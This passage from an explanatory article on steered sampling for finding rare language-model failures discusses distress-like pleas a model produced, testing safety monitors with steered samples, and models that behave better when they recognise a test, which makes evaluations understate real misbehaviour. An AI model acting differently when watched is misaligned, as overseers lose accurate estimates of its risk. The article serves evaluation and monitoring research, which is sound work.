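- **The model was in distress.** Straznickas thought that models of this size, no more than 7 billion parameters, were almost certainly too small to be conscious, but was less sure about larger ones. One reader replied that small size does not rule out suffering, since many animals with small brains can feel pain.
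- **The computation was unlike anything human.** The training had pushed the model far from normal text, so words that signal distress in people may have had no such connection to what was happening inside it.
- **Readers noticed the pleas and ignored the rest.** The model also repeated meaningless fragments, which nobody found disturbing.
- **The model was imitating fiction.** Its training data includes stories about people who are forced to act against their will. Straznickas answered that nothing in the prompt said the model was being forced, so it would still be interesting if the model had connected the situation with those stories.
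- **Earlier training had rewarded distress.** A model may have learned that apologising or sounding upset after a mistake earns a better score.

We can't tell from this run which of these explanations is right. Straznickas did not keep the version of the code with the error, and the account doesn't report how many outputs contained pleas, so we can't tell whether the error made them more common. Two earlier projects that used other methods had produced similar outputs, which suggests that the error was not the only cause. But those projects also pushed models hard toward outputs the models were trained to avoid.

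Further experiments could test some of the explanations, though they would not establish whether the model felt anything. Researchers could train the twist function with and without the error, then count the pleas in a random sample of all the outputs. They could also check whether the reward model scores distress highly. One reader suggested training a model on mathematics and then forcing it to give wrong answers. If it pleaded just as often, the harmful subject matter would be an unlikely cause.

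The account also provides very little evidence about the original model. The pleas came from a sampler that faulty training had altered, and Straznickas does not report how probable they were under the original model. An evaluator would need that probability, or similar pleas in unsteered outputs, before attributing the pleas to the deployed model.

### What unweighted samples are good for

Many uses of steered samples do not require knowing how often the behaviour occurs. Skapars and Manino argue that developers often learn more from an example than from a probability. An estimate that a model encourages self-harm once in 100,000 replies shows that there is a problem. A transcript might show that the model starts by agreeing with everything a distressed user says and then cannot disagree when the user mentions self-harm. The developer can test that explanation on unsteered replies and change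 the training.

Examples of rare failures are also scarce before release. A developer who needs 1,000 examples of a one-in-a-million failure would have to generate about a billion ordinary replies. A steered sampler could produce the 1,000 examples in an afternoon, and some would be useful even if the model never wrote those exact words.

The case for steered sampling is strongest in testing monitors, the classifiers that check a deployed model's outputs for misbehaviour. If a monitor fails to flag a steered reply that plainly gives dangerous medical advice, the monitor has a flaw, however unlikely that reply was without steering. The developer can fix the flaw without knowing how often the deployed model would produce such replies.

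There is some evidence that steered texts can be realistic enough for this. In BLOOM-WILT, they were about as varied as ordinary texts and specific to the model that produced them. Qwen's steered replies had an average per-token probability of 41.8% under Qwen, but between 12% and 19% under the three other models. This result partly follows from the method, because LogitTilt takes both sets of probabilities from the same model, but it shows that the replies were not just generic harmful text.

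However, a monitor's score on steered samples can be misleading, because token-by-token steering can change the mix of failures. In the a/b example, a monitor that catches every failure beginning with a and none beginning with b could catch 90% of the steered samples but only 15% of the failures in real use. Weighting the samples would correct the score.

A monitor trained on steered misbehaviour and unsteered harmless replies could learn to detect the steering instead of the misbehaviour. Garcés Arias and colleagues distinguished human from machine writing very accurately using only two features, how predictable the text was and how varied its vocabulary was, and their accuracy depended on the sampling settings. Developers can reduce this risk by adding harmless replies steered in the same way to the training data, and by testing the monitor on whatever unsteered failures they have.

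### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly weighted estimate describes only how the model responds to the prompt it received. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the estimate will understate how often it misbehaves with real users. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real conversation in 1,000 but in only one recognisable test in a million. A steered sampler run on those tests would give an estimate of about one in a million, even with an excellent judge and thousands of effective samples.

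*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise tests, and provides software for measuring how easily models recognise a given test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activations of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier ranked the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time for every model. The paper also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model too often mentioned being tested.

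Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work that found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The size of the problem probably varies widely between models. But a 1% threshold is too coarse for rare failures. If a model's failure rate rose from one in a million in tests to one in 1,000 in real use, the difference would still fall below that threshold.

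Steering could also hide signs that the model has recognised a test. If a model usually behaves well after remarking that it is being tested, a sampler that favours misbehaviour will tend to drop replies with such remarks, so an evaluator should look for them in unsteered replies. Skapars and Manino suggest making the tests more realistic by starting from real users' messages and extending conversations to ten or more turns.

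### What a report on steered samples should state

Readers can judge a steered result only if the evaluator says how they obtained it. The table lists the main items, with invented entries for a test of one harmful request:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 20 wordings of the request, all listed, with the deployed system prompt |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, as deployed; content filter switched off |
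| Steering | Method, strength, any blocked tokens, and how the evaluator selected the outputs shown |
| Estimated frequency | 2 in 100,000 replies, averaged over the wordings; 95% interval 1 to 4 in 100,000, from ten independent runs |
| Effective sample size | 140 from 20,000 steered outputs; the largest weight is 4% of the total |
| Judge error | People confirmed 46 of the 50 flagged outputs with the largest weights, and found misbehaviour in 6 of 200 outputs that the judge passed |
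| Unsteered replication | 200,000 rollouts with the same prompts and settings; 9 flagged, 5 confirmed |
| Control | The same steering applied to a model known not to have the behaviour |
| Test recognition | The share of unsteered replies that mention a test |

Evaluators should list every wording because harmless changes can alter the risk by several powers of ten. They should also give the highest and lowest estimates, since an average can hide one very risky wording.

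Some of this is already normal practice elsewhere. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes dashboards that show the effective sample size, the share of positive samples, and the width of the confidence interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a measured rate for the judge's false positives and false negatives, and reporting a confidence interval for the corrected rate. The evaluator should measure the judge's errors on both steered and unsteered outputs, because a judge that works well on ordinary replies may fail on unusual ones.

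The unsteered replication is the most useful check in the table. In the example, five confirmed failures in 200,000 rollouts give a rate of 2.5 in 100,000, close to the weighted estimate. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of rollouts must be about three divided by the estimated rate, or 150,000 here. If the estimate is one in a billion, the evaluator would need about three billion rollouts, which is impractical. They can still run as many unsteered rollouts as is practical and report the resulting upper limit on the rate.

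An evaluator who has not calculated importance weights should write "not estimated" in the frequency row rather than the share of steered outputs that misbehave, because that share depends on how strongly the evaluator steered the sampling.
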